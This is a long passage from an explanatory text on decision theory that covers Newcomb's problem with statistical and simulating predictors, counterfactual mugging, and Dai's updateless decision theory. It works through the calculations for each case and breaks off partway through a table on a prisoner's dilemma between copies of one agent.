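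In 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published an experiment that gives some idea of how people would behave. They told 40 participants that a program from MIT had predicted their choice by analysing their answers to earlier questions. They also said that 92% of those who took one box had found the larger prize, against 17% of those who took both. The program did not exist. The stakes were about a dollar, and 65% of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that, applied to the earlier answers, would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures overstate the rule's accuracy, since they chose it using the same 40 people, but he finds it plausible that a real program could do much better than chance.

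### What the player must not know

A player who knows too much about this Predictor doesn't face Newcomb's problem. Neal illustrates this with a story other philosophers wrote to mock two-boxers. An oracle called Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. But she could have worked out before choosing that Cassandra expects philosophy students to two-box. Her choice therefore gave her no further information about the box's contents, and EDT would also have recommended taking both.

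If a player doesn't know her category, her choice is evidence about it. In the two-category example, 110 of the 150 one-boxers are in the second category, so if she takes one box, she is 73% likely to be in that category. The probability that the box is full is then 0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139, or 0.77. If she takes both boxes, she is only 10.6% likely to be in the second category, and the probability of a full box is 0.23. Under EDT, taking one box is worth $770,000 and taking both is worth $231,000. Under CDT, taking both is always worth $1,000 more than taking one.

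A real player knows many private facts about herself and might think she is too unusual for the statistics to apply. Neal calculates how much difference this should make in a case where the Predictor is right 70% of the time and the player has a trait that she shares with a fifth of the population and that the Predictor knows nothing about. If she has little idea how people with the trait choose, she should think the Predictor is 56% likely to be right about her. That falls short of Neal's strict conditions for a Newcomb problem, but EDT still recommends taking one box. A player with firm beliefs about how people like her choose could reach a much lower figure.

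### The same forecast for everyone

Neal also describes a simpler, impersonal problem. The Predictor finds out whether most people in some population would take one box. If so, it fills every player's opaque box, and otherwise it leaves them all empty. The players know the size of the majority, say 80%, but not which choice the majority makes.

Suppose a player gives each possibility a probability of one half and thinks of herself as typical. If she takes one box, the probability that most people do so is

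(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same calculation, if she takes both boxes, there is an 80% chance that most people do. Under EDT, the expected value is therefore $800,000 for taking one box and $201,000 for taking both. But the Predictor has never examined her, and it would have made the same decision about filling her box if she had stayed at home.

Neal argues that one-boxers can't taunt two-boxers for being poor in this case. If anyone finds a million, everyone does, so two-boxers always get $1,000 more than the one-boxers around them. Two-boxers expect to be poor only because they take their own choice as evidence of what the majority does.

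The taunt applies again if the Predictor visits many towns. If 80% of people take one box in half of the towns and 80% take both in the other half, one-boxers average $800,000 overall and two-boxers $201,000, although two-boxers do better in every town. The same reversal occurs in the original problem, with full and empty boxes in place of towns. The impersonal version makes the comparison within a town easier to picture and the comparison across towns less tempting, but it doesn't refute someone who thinks the comparison across towns is the right one.

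### Neal's case for taking both boxes

Neal starts from the smoking lesion, where nearly everyone agrees that the agent should smoke. He then blocks the tickle defence by changing the story so that everyone wants to smoke and knows the statistics. The lesion now makes people more likely to reason causally and smoke, while people without it tend to reason evidentially and abstain. The agent can't tell from an urge to smoke whether she has the lesion, and her choice remains evidence of it until she makes it. Neal thinks she should still smoke, because she knows that smoking does her no harm.

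Neal extends this argument to the statistical Predictor. Something in the players' upbringing, genes or reading affects both how they choose and how similar people chose in the Predictor's data. He argues that if a player knew exactly what these influences were, she would see that she should take both boxes. Since this is true whatever the influences are, she should also take both boxes when she doesn't know them.

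Neal illustrates the point with a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and the books they have read. The Predictor may be using church lists, library loans or bowling scores. A player about to take both boxes has only a vague idea why the opaque one is probably empty, and Neal suspects that this vagueness leads people to one-box. With a lesion there are two possibilities, both easy to picture, but here there are too many to go through. Shafir and Tversky found that some people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they don't know the other player's choice, though they would defect if they knew it, whatever it was. They called this "quasi-magical thinking".

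Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, rejects the inference from what a player should do when she knows the prediction to what she should do when she doesn't. John Pollock had argued for this inference using a player who can take a genetic test that reveals what the Predictor forecast. She would take both boxes whatever the test showed, so Pollock concluded that she should take both without it. Ahmed replies that her choice is evidence of what is in the box only before the test, so she may reasonably choose differently afterwards. He argues that insisting the test makes no difference assumes that EDT is wrong.

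Neal answers by imagining a test for the lesion. He thinks an agent following EDT would pay for the test and then smoke regardless of the result, which he finds clearly irrational. But EDT doesn't seem to recommend this. With the figures used earlier for the lesion, abstaining without a test is worth −200,000. If the agent takes the test, she will smoke regardless of the result, and her chance of cancer beforehand is one half, so testing is worth −499,000 minus the fee (assuming that taking the test isn't itself a sign of the lesion). EDT therefore recommends refusing the test even if it is free. Refusing free information because it would change one's decision is hardly more attractive, so Neal can restate his objection. An evidential theorist can still accept the consequence, as Ahmed's reply allows.

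### When the Predictor may be simulating you

Neal doesn't think that statistics could make a Predictor right 9,999 times in 10,000. Some people's choices depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or whether their pencil breaks in the middle of a sum. To forecast these choices, he argues, the Predictor would have to measure the player's brain and run a detailed simulation of her thoughts and surroundings. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and nobody knows whether an imperfect one would be good enough.

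Neal assumes functionalism, the view that anything that works the same way as a mind is conscious. The simulation would then be conscious and have the same thoughts as the player, and neither could tell which of the two it was. The real player gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, but if the simulation "takes" one box, that causes the Predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real player's box.

Let s be the chooser's probability of being the simulation, and suppose that she wants the real player to get as much money as possible in either case. Then

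U(one-boxing) − U(two-boxing) = s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

= s × $1,001,000 − $1,000

One-boxing has the higher causal expected utility when s, the chooser's probability that she is the simulation, is greater than 1/1001. Neal sets s at one half, which puts one-boxing $499,500 ahead, but even someone 99% sure that she is flesh and blood should take one box. This argument uses ordinary causal decision theory. It doesn't require a choice to affect the past or an abstract computation to have an output, because the chooser might be the simulation, and the Predictor fills the box after the simulation chooses.

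The argument depends on what the simulation wants. The Predictor will presumably switch it off soon after it chooses, so it won't spend any of the money. If the simulation cared only about itself, the chooser could ignore the possibility of being simulated, and CDT would recommend two boxes again. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in a being that shares nearly all the real player's thoughts and can never be sure that it isn't her. CDT still recommends one box if the simulation cares a little about the real player. When s is one half, it need only value a dollar in her pocket at more than a tenth of a cent in its own.

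Readers who reject functionalism can avoid the conclusion. If the simulation has no experiences, a player who has experiences knows that she is real, and Neal thinks she should treat the simulation's output like any other statistical forecast and take both boxes. Others may object that the scenario violates the terms of the problem, since the player is supposed to know that the boxes in front of her are already full or empty. Neal accepts this as a possible reading and says that it makes a nearly perfect Predictor impossible.

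The causal theorist takes one box because she doesn't know whether she is the real player or the simulated one, and the Predictor's accuracy plays no direct part. If she knew that the simulated room had green walls and the real room had white ones, then on seeing white walls she would take both boxes under CDT, even if the colour made no difference to how well the simulation tracked her choice. EDT would still recommend one box, so the two theories agree about simulation only while the player can't tell which room she is in.

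### Imposing a theory on everyone

Sjölander takes the perspective of a policy-maker who could make a whole population follow one decision theory, perhaps through education. He compares how much people would win on average under each theory. In his causal model, the theory a person follows affects what she does and may also affect the forecast directly, for example through eye movements or neural activity that the Predictor can detect.

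Let x be the small prize and z the large one. Assume that CDT makes everyone take both boxes, that EDT makes everyone take one, and that the Predictor forecasts two-boxing with probability c in the first population and e in the second. The average winnings are

- under CDT: x + z × (1 − c)
- under EDT: z × (1 − e)

CDT does better when c − e is less than x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. If switching the population from EDT to CDT raises the chance of a two-boxing forecast by one percentage point, people following CDT each gain $1,000 from the visible box and lose an average of $10,000 from the other.

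Sjölander's test uses the same ratio as Lewis's test for when EDT recommends one box, but Lewis's probabilities compare people who happen to choose differently, while Sjölander's compare the same population under two theories. In Neal's two-category example, the difference in the probability of a full box is 0.54 under Lewis's comparison, because a one-boxer's box is full 77% of the time and a two-boxer's 23%. Under Sjölander's comparison, the difference may be zero. Teaching people causal decision theory doesn't change their height or birthplace, so a Predictor that kept using its old statistics would fill just as many boxes as before. If it collected new statistics after the lessons, it would find that everyone now two-boxes and fill none.

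Sjölander also considers theories that tell people to randomize. Suppose everyone takes both boxes with probability p, and the Predictor forecasts two-boxing with probability p². A theory of this kind can do better than both CDT and EDT, but the gain here is tiny. The best value of p is 0.0005, which earns only 25 cents more on average than always taking one box.

A two-boxer has no reason to dispute this, because CDT already recommends acquiring a disposition to one-box before the forecast, and the policy-maker can still give everyone that disposition. The result ranks theories by what would happen if everyone adopted them, but it does not settle what a person should do once the boxes are in front of her.

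### A learner whose policy the Predictor reads

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) have a program face a Predictor of this second kind. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision for agents that have no good grounds for assigning probabilities to some possibilities. Such an agent judges each policy by its worst expected result across those possibilities. The agent has no observation to respond to here, so a policy is a probability p of taking one box.

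The visible box held $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The Predictor read the agent's policy directly. If its accuracy was a, it forecast one-boxing with probability p × (2a − 1) + (1 − a), so a perfect Predictor matched the agent's own rate and a Predictor with an accuracy of 0.5 guessed at random. The agent's expected winnings were therefore

10 × [p × (2a − 1) + (1 − a)] + (1 − p)

As p, the probability of one-boxing, increases, expected winnings change at the rate 10 × (2a − 1) − 1, where a is the predictor's accuracy. This rate is positive when a is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it. At an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing earns $9 on average and two-boxing earns $2.

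The experiment checks that the program works, but it is weak evidence about decision theory. The designers gave the agent the payoffs and the Predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and their formula already made the forecast depend on the policy. Any agent that maximized the formula would have done the same. Aryal and colleagues say that their agent beats a CDT agent and, unlike an EDT agent, takes one box for the right reason. But their agent picks its policy before the Predictor reads it. A causal theorist who could also choose a policy beforehand would pick the same one, because moving from two-boxing to one-boxing would change the forecast by 2a − 1. Sjölander's condition gives the same threshold of 0.55.

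### The disagreement that remains

Knowing the Predictor's method settles some cases. Under either theory, a player who knows how the Predictor treats her category should take both boxes, and a player who may be a simulation and cares about the real player should take only one. Someone who can still choose which policy the Predictor will read should choose one-boxing if the Predictor is accurate enough. In these cases it is fair to call the original problem underspecified, because two people who imagined different Predictors could give opposite answers without disagreeing about rationality.

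For the statistical Predictor, by contrast, Neal specifies the categories, the numbers and the source of the data. The only thing the player must not know is which category she is in. An evidential theorist and a causal theorist can accept all these details and agree that her choice is a sign of what is in the box but has no effect on it. They still disagree by more than half a million dollars about what one-boxing is worth to her compared with two-boxing.

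Under functional decision theory, the right choice when facing Neal's Predictor depends on how the people in its sample made their decisions, because the theory's case for one-boxing assumes that the forecast depends on the agent's reasoning. If enough of them reasoned as the agent does, her reaching a different conclusion would mean different statistics and perhaps a different forecast, so she should take one box. If they decided by temperament or upbringing, her reasoning has no bearing on the data, and she should take both.

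## Counterfactual mugging and the first version of updateless decision theory

In Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses without knowing what is in the opaque box. The argument for one-boxing depends on that ignorance, because the agent's choice stops being evidence about the contents once she can see them. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) described a case in which the agent already knows how everything has turned out, and asked whether she should pay for a prize she knows she won't receive.

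### A request for $100 after the toss

The Predictor tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so it asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. The Predictor is honest, and it can predict whether you would pay even when it never asks. If you pay, you lose $100 and get nothing in return.

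Nesov rules out several ordinary reasons to pay. You first heard of the game when the Predictor told you the result, so you couldn't have signed a contract beforehand that would cost you $1,000 for refusing. You will never meet the Predictor again. The coin also lands the same way in nearly all quantum branches of reality, so you can't hope that it landed heads in another branch where a copy of you collects the prize.

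Paying seems absurd to someone who has already lost the toss, though it looked like a good deal beforehand, when both results were equally likely.

| | Tails | Heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are someone who would pay | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| You are someone who would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

According to a comment on *Counterfactual Mugging*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar case before Nesov published his. The case came from Joshua Von Korff and involves a traveller in ancient Greece who meets either a beggar or a god each day.

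### Why EDT and CDT refuse

By the time the Predictor asks you to pay, you know that the coin landed tails. Under EDT, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. Paying would be strong evidence that the Predictor predicted you would pay, but that prediction earns you money only if the coin lands heads. The values are the same under CDT, because paying causes you to lose $100.

Salamon's two ways of altering the world also give the same result here, unlike in Newcomb's problem. If you pay, both leave you $100 poorer, because neither changes how the coin landed. Two people can therefore agree completely about what would happen if you paid and still disagree about whether you should. Someone who pays must be giving weight to a result she knows did not occur.

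Both theories would have recommended paying if applied early enough. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this dynamic inconsistency. An agent offered the chance to commit in advance strictly prefers a different choice from the one it would make at the time. In a familiar example, an impatient person prefers $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year, but takes the $100 when the year is up. Her preference between sooner and later payment changes as the dates approach. In counterfactual mugging, the agent wants money just as much throughout, and only its information changes.

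What counts as early enough depends on the theory. Suppose the Predictor studies the agent first, then tosses the coin, then announces the result.

| When the agent can commit | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Predictor studies it | Pay | Pay |
| After that, but before it learns the result | Refuse | Pay |
| After it learns the result | Refuse | Refuse |

The middle row repeats Newcomb's problem. Let f be the agent's probability that the Predictor has already forecast payment. Under CDT, the agent's commitment can't affect f:

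- U(commit to paying) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × f × 10,000
- U(commit to refusing) = 0.5 × f × 10,000

Committing to pay is $50 worse than committing to refuse, whatever f is. Under EDT, with a perfect Predictor, f is 1 if the agent commits to paying and 0 if it commits to refusing, so paying is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth $0. These answers assume that the agent assigns zero probability to being a simulation inside the Predictor.

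Game theorists meet the same conflict when they study threats. Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Bob won't steal if he is sure she means it, but once he has stolen a little, carrying out the threat only leaves her worse off. Standard game theory rules out her plan because it requires plans to be "subgame-perfect", meaning that each step is worth taking when the time comes. An updateless agent drops that requirement, so Alice can rationally carry out the threat if people like Bob rarely steal from someone who would, just as the museum director could refuse a ransom because refusal makes thefts rare.

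### Dai's algorithm

In August 2009, five months after Nesov's post, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) described an algorithm that pays in counterfactual mugging. Dai wrote the post partly because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish timeless decision theory soon. In the comments, Dai credited Nesov with the idea of solving the case by not updating. Gary Drescher commented that he had argued in his book *Good and Real* for giving up the $1,000 in a version of Newcomb's problem even when the large box is empty. Dai's post did not name the theory, but within a week Yudkowsky called it "updateless decision theory" in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*.

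Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of bits, X, which contains all its memories and sensory data. It must choose an output string, Y. It can't find the answer by running S, because the question is what S should be.

The algorithm chooses by evaluating what would follow if S returned Y on input X instead of some other string, Z. Dai separates two kinds of consequence.

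- **Computational consequences.** Any program that calls S with input X receives Y, and whatever the program does next may depend on that.
- **Logical consequences.** Some programs never call S but call another routine whose output is tied to it. The routine might always return the same string as S, as the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune always agree, or it might return only the first bit of that string.

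Dai also treats a physical universe as a program, a long computation that runs S at some point along with everything else that happens. The agent doesn't know which program describes its universe, so the designer gives it a list of candidates.

The full algorithm needs three ingredients:

1. A list of programs that the agent cares about, ⟨P1, P2, P3, …⟩.
2. A utility function U. If E1 is the complete history of what happens when P1 runs, E2 the history of P2, and so on, then U assigns a number to each combination ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩.
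3. A subroutine that Dai calls the "mathematical intuition". For each possible output Y, it supplies a probability distribution P_Y over those combinations, which states how the programs are likely to run if S returns Y on input X.

When the agent receives X, it considers every possible Y and computes

EU(Y) = sum over all combinations ⟨E1, E2, …⟩ of P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩)

It then returns the Y with the highest total. One reader asked how the choice of Y could affect this sum, since both functions apply to histories and not to Y. The subscript indicates that each output has its own distribution over histories, so changing the output changes how likely each history is.

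The formula is simpler if the agent's preferences about what happens in one program don't depend on what happens in the others. The agent then gives each program a separate utility function and a weight. The weights serve as the agent's prior and stay the same whatever X contains. The expected utility of Y is the weighted sum of the utility the agent expects from each program if S returns Y.

Dai did not claim that anyone could build this agent. He named two open problems: how to reason under mathematical uncertainty, and how to translate someone's preferences about the world into preferences about programs. He used expected utility for mathematical uncertainty only as a placeholder. How to define the mathematical intuition has since become a subject of its own.

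Dai reached the idea through Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically. If that is so, no choice creates or removes a structure, and Dai couldn't see what consequences a choice could have except logical ones. He suggested treating Tegmark's hypothesis as the default setting for a decision theory. But the algorithm doesn't depend on the hypothesis and works just as well with a list of one program.

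### Running the algorithm on Nesov's case

Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program. In his version the Predictor asks for money on heads and gives the reward on tails, the reverse of Nesov's arrangement. With Nesov's labels, the program works like this:

1. Set the agent's balance to $100.
2. If the coin is tails, run S on the input "tails". If S returns "pay", subtract $100 from the balance.
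3. If the coin is heads, run the Predictor's forecasting routine to find out what S would return on the input "tails". If the forecast is "pay", add $10,000 to the balance.

The agent values the two runs equally and counts each dollar as one unit of utility. Suppose the forecasting routine is perfect. If S returns "pay", the balance ends at $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads. If S returns "refuse", the balance ends at $100 either way.

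- EU(pay) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = 5,050
- EU(refuse) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100

The agent pays. The difference is $4,950, as in Nesov's calculation, which left out the starting balance.

The Predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Let a be the probability that it forecasts "pay" if S returns "pay", and b the probability that it forecasts "pay" if S returns "refuse". The mathematical intuition supplies both probabilities.

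- EU(pay) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000a) = 50 + 5,000a
- EU(refuse) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000b) = 100 + 5,000b

Paying is better when 5,000 × (a − b) is greater than 50, or

a − b > 0.01

So the agent pays if paying raises the chance of the reward by more than one percentage point. If the Predictor is equally accurate about payers and refusers, the agent pays when that accuracy is above 50.5%.

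A biased coin makes the role of the prior easier to see. If tails has probability h, the agent pays when

(1 − h) × 10,000 × (a − b) > h × 100

With a perfect Predictor, this holds for any h below 100/101, or about 0.99, so the agent would pay even if it had expected a 98% chance of losing the toss. An agent that updates sets h to 1 when it hears the result, so the left side becomes zero and it refuses. The two agents may use the same formula with the same a and b and differ only in h.

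### Bayesian prediction without updating

Although the agent never updates, its output can still depend on what it observes, because X is an input to S.

A reader of *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) explained how this works, and cousin_it, a pseudonymous forum writer, agreed. Changing S's output on X affects only the programs that call S with that input or otherwise depend on the result. Every other program adds the same amount to the expected utility of each option, so the agent can ignore those programs when comparing options. A Bayesian would set their probabilities to zero and scale up the rest to sum to one. Scaling every option's expected utility by the same factor doesn't change which option is best. This is why the walker with the barometer made the same choice whether or not she updated first.

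Dai's own example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. The agent sees the balls drawn one at a time without replacement, and before each draw it states a probability that the ball will be red. Its score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up, so it scores 0 if it was certain and right, −1 if it gave that colour a probability of one half, and −2 if it gave one quarter. Dai's world program takes a number that fixes the order of the balls. The agent gives equal weight to all 10! = 3,628,800 orders and tries to get the highest average total score.

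S has to return a number for each possible history of draws. Let q be its output when the only ball drawn so far is red. Then q affects the score only in orders that begin with red.

- In 5 × 4 × 8! = 806,400 orders, the second ball is also red, and the agent scores log q.
- In 5 × 5 × 8! = 1,008,000 orders, the second ball is white, and it scores log(1 − q).

To maximise 806,400 × log q + 1,008,000 × log(1 − q), the agent sets q to 806,400/1,814,400, which is 4/9. A Bayesian who had seen one red ball would give the same answer, since four of the nine remaining balls are red. The same calculation for any other history gives the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. Dai printed one run of the program:

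| Draw | Probability given to red | Ball drawn | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | Red | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.444 | Red | −2.17 |
| 3 | 0.375 | White | −2.85 |
| 4 | 0.429 | White | −3.66 |
| 5 | 0.500 | Red | −4.66 |
| 6 | 0.400 | Red | −5.98 |
| 7 | 0.250 | Red | −7.98 |
| 8 to 10 | 0 | White | −7.98 |

The total is −7.98 in every order, because these predictions assign the same probability to all 252 possible sequences of colours. An agent that always answered 0.5 would score −10.

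The shortcut works for the urn because what S returns after a red ball has no effect on orders that begin with white. Counterfactual mugging doesn't meet that condition. On heads, nobody asks the agent for money, but the Predictor still works out what S would return on "tails". What happens in the heads run depends on that output, so the agent can't leave the heads run out of the comparison.

Yudkowsky congratulated Dai in the comments but called one implication "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards". Suppose that if a coin lands tails, you wake in a red room, and if it lands heads, one copy of you wakes in a red room and an enormous number wake in green rooms. If you wake in a red room, you might conclude that the coin almost certainly landed tails, since a typical copy would have seen green on heads. Dai's agent would bet as though the chance were still one half, because S has to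 answer in exactly one red room whichever way the coin lands.

### Newcomb's problem in the same form

A world program for Newcomb's problem has two steps. First, a forecasting routine computes what S will return, and the program puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the result is "one box". Then the program runs S and pays out. If the Predictor forecasts by simulating the agent, the program calls S twice on the same input, once in the simulation and once for real. Dai noted that S can deduce from the program's code that it is called twice. S returns the same answer both times, so "one box" is worth $1,000,000 and "both boxes" is worth $1,000.

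The agent does not take one box against every Predictor. Let a be the probability that the opaque box is full if S returns "one box", and b the probability if S returns "both boxes".

- EU(one box) = 1,000,000a
- EU(both boxes) = 1,000,000b + 1,000

One-boxing is better when a − b is greater than 0.001. Lewis's test for EDT has the same form, but its probabilities are conditional on learning of the act, while a and b come from the mathematical intuition. If the mathematical intuition includes no link between the forecast and the output, a equals b and the agent takes both boxes, as it would under CDT.

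How the theory handles Neal's statistical Predictor, which forecasts from facts such as birthplace, depends on how the mathematical intuition works. If the intuition covers only what follows logically from the output of S, it may imply that nothing in the Predictor's data depends on that output, but if it also treats the output as evidence about which category the agent belongs to, it will imply a strong link. The dispute between causal and evidential theorists then becomes a dispute about how the intuition should work. LessWrong's page describes Dai's approach as closer to EDT and timeless decision theory as closer to CDT. In the page's notation, EDT maximises expected utility given the act and the observation, and the first version of updateless decision theory drops the observation. The act must then mean "returning this output on this input", because otherwise the observation would play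 no part in the choice.

A commenter tried to supply the link directly by proposing a game in which the world program consults an oracle for the agent's future output. The agent can put each possible choice in the oracle's place, run the program and pick the choice with the best result. It then one-boxes without any intuition about mathematics. Dai objected that an AI meeting the Predictor in real life would have to work out for itself which parts of its surroundings depended on its output, and that a person who labelled those parts in advance would have solved most of the problem for it.

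The link can also fail when the Predictor reasons about the agent correctly. In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, the agent has far more computing power than the Predictor. The Predictor can reason that the agent will simulate it, learn the forecast, and then take both boxes whatever the forecast was. It therefore forecasts two-boxing, and the agent gets $1,000. cousin_it reported that agents using the versions of updateless theory then available, which chose by searching for proofs, would find no proof that one-boxing led to a one-boxing forecast. Nesov thought such a Predictor was no different from a rock with "two boxes" written on it. Dai disagreed, because the Predictor reaches its forecast by thinking about how the agent will decide.

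When the forecast does depend on the agent's algorithm, the theories compare as follows.

| | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Refuse |
| EDT | One box | Refuse |
| Timeless decision theory | One box | Refuse |
| Updateless decision theory | One box | Pay |

Yudkowsky said that timeless decision theory didn't cover counterfactual mugging, because the agent's probability for heads is no longer one half once it has seen the coin. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai revised his theory in February 2010 so that the agent chooses a whole policy instead of one output at a time. This change makes no difference in counterfactual mugging, because the agent has only one request to answer.

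### Paying when you know you gain nothing

Most people who object to Dai's result accept the arithmetic but object that the agent hands over $100 while knowing that the coin landed tails, that the Predictor will never return, and that the $10,000 was never on offer. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Wolfgang Schwarz states a principle behind the case for two-boxing: you should not choose an act if you know some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Someone who pays after tails violates this principle, and unlike a one-boxer, she can't even expect to be rich.

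Average winnings don't settle whether to pay, because the two sides disagree, as in Newcomb's problem, about which people to compare. If 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers meet the Predictor, about half of each group will get tails and be asked for $100. Over the whole group, payers win about $4,950 on average and refusers win nothing. Among those asked for money, however, every payer loses $100 and no refuser loses anything. According to LessWrong, Nesov took the slogan "rationalists should win" as a possible reason to refuse.

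One commenter under Nesov's post answered the objection by imagining that the coin had landed heads. The Predictor tells you that it would have given you $10,000, but it simulated your answer on tails and you refused. You would then wish you were someone who pays, and the commenter concluded that being such a person requires paying when tails comes up. Another replied that the coin has already landed, so paying now can't improve anyone's chances. The first commenter shows that a disposition to pay is worth having, but not that paying is rational once the coin has landed tails. A causal theorist will deny the second claim, just as she denies that one-boxing is rational after the forecast even though she recommends becoming a one-boxer before it.

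Paying seems less strange in a more ordinary story. A lottery with a $10,000 prize has only two tickets left, at $100 each. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money. The ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it, but it loses, and he asks you for his $100. Several readers thought you owed it to him. Others pointed out that you have a friendship with Bob to protect and would like him to do the same again, two reasons that Nesov excluded from his own case.

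In another variation, the Predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on the other result. Payers end up $9,900 ahead every time, and refusers get nothing. An agent following CDT still refuses. This is a good argument against CDT but a weaker one for ignoring observations, since an agent following EDT may pay too. If it expects that it would answer the same way on either result, paying on tails is evidence that it would have paid on heads. Making the requests less alike, for example by asking for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, weakens that evidence.

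### Four motives for acting as an updateless agent would

Stastny (2023), in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, asks what could persuade someone who doesn't already accept the theory to act in accordance with it. By definition, doing so would seem bad by her current standards. Stastny finds four possible motives and argues that they lead to different behaviour.

The first is an earlier commitment. An agent can't foresee every problem, but it can resolve to act in each one as it would have wanted to commit itself, had it known about the problem. Forum writers call the result "Son of X", where X is the decision theory the agent started with. Such an agent pays because of a resolution it made by following X. But this gives no reason to pay to an agent that meets the Predictor before making any commitment, as the agent in Nesov's case does.

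The theory an agent starts with still affects what it does after it commits. Suppose an agent rewrites itself at 7 a.m., but the Predictor studied it at 6:59 and tosses the coin at noon. If the agent started with CDT, its successor, Son of CDT, refuses to pay, because the rewriting can't have caused a forecast based on the earlier code. Son of EDT can still pay, because the original agent's decision to rewrite itself is evidence of what the Predictor found a minute earlier. Yudkowsky thought that most people would find it absurd to treat a Predictor that studied the agent at 6:59 differently from one that did so at 7:01. For a causal theorist, this is the same distinction as the one between binding herself before the forecast and choosing after it.

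The post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests describing behaviour such as paying in counterfactual mugging as cooperation with your past self. On this view, the reason to pay lies outside decision theory, though the recommendations stay the same. This makes paying easier to accept, but it gives up the claim that a correct theory of choice requires it.

Stastny's second motive is concern for the world where the coin landed heads. The agent may think that world really exists, or it may simply care about what happens in worlds that don't. Paying is then worthwhile because the benefit in the heads world outweighs the cost in this one. This reasoning applies even to an agent that never had a chance to commit, provided it thinks it likely enough that someone like it exists in the heads world. It does not work under orthodox CDT, because an act in this world causes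 nothing in that one. Nesov's stipulation about the coin was meant to rule out real copies in the heads world, which leaves only concern for a world the agent believes is unreal.

The third motive is the possibility of being a simulation, which also led Neal's causal theorist to take one box. When the coin lands heads, the Predictor may simulate the agent hearing that it landed tails. An agent that wants its real counterpart to have as much money as possible should therefore pay if its probability of being in such a simulation is above 1/101. But this argument requires the Predictor to tell the simulation something false about the coin, and Nesov's Predictor is honest. Stastny adds that the Predictor might save effort with a rough simulation that answers differently from the real agent, or might simulate an agent with the same algorithm but other goals. If you wanted paperclips, it could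 test a version of you that wanted staplers, and that version would have no reason to earn you any paperclips.

| Motive for paying | Does it cover an agent that had no chance to commit? | Is it open to a causal theorist? |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier general commitment | No | Yes, if the Predictor studies the agent after the commitment |
| Concern for the heads world | Yes, if such a world seems likely enough to exist | No |
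| Possibly being a simulation | Yes | Yes |

These motives also differ if the Predictor replaces the coin with an unknown digit of π, because the digit is the same in every possible world.

The fourth motive is dissatisfaction with the alternatives. Someone might reject CDT because it recommends taking two boxes, reject EDT because of the smoking lesion, return to EDT because of the tickle defence, perhaps abandon it again because of the termite letter, and be left with updateless theory. Stastny finds this unpersuasive as a reason to pay in the hardest cases, because whether paying counts as winning is itself in dispute. He gives more weight to another complaint. Theories that update need a rule for how likely you are to be one copy of yourself rather than another, and some combinations of such a rule with EDT or CDT lead an agent to accept bets that together guarantee a loss.

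### A rival who rewards refusal

An early commenter under Nesov's post described a second being, as honest and as skilled as the Predictor, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the Predictor's request, without asking them anything or offering them a choice. Suppose you will meet one of the two beings, and that the probability of meeting the second is p. A policy of paying the Predictor on tails is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950, while refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33.

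An agent that updates can ignore the rival once it has met the Predictor, but an updateless agent still uses the probabilities it had before the meeting. If it gave the two beings equal probability beforehand, refusing had an expected value of $5,000 and paying $2,475, so it should refuse even after meeting the Predictor. Other commenters replied that one can invent a further being to cancel out the rival, and that a person in Nesov's story has reason to believe in the Predictor and no reason to believe in anyone else. But that reason comes from meeting the Predictor, so an updateless agent can't use it. It can dismiss the rival only if its prior already made the rival unlikely, and Stastny lists the choice of prior among the unsettled questions in updateless theory.

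## Copies of one agent and the move from acts to policies

In counterfactual mugging, the agent's answer matters both on tails, when the Predictor asks for it, and on heads, when the Predictor forecasts it. A decision can also matter in two places without a Predictor, if two copies of an agent face it. Dai (2002), in *SSA and game theory*, had already considered two copies of one person choosing between two options. He concluded that the case needs game theory because the copies' decisions interact, even though both copies want the same things.

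### A prisoner's dilemma against your double

In a problem set from MIT OpenCourseWare, you have a double whom you have never met and will never meet. Each of you chooses A or B, and the choices determine how much money goes to each person's favourite charity.

| | She chooses A | She chooses B |
|---|---|---|
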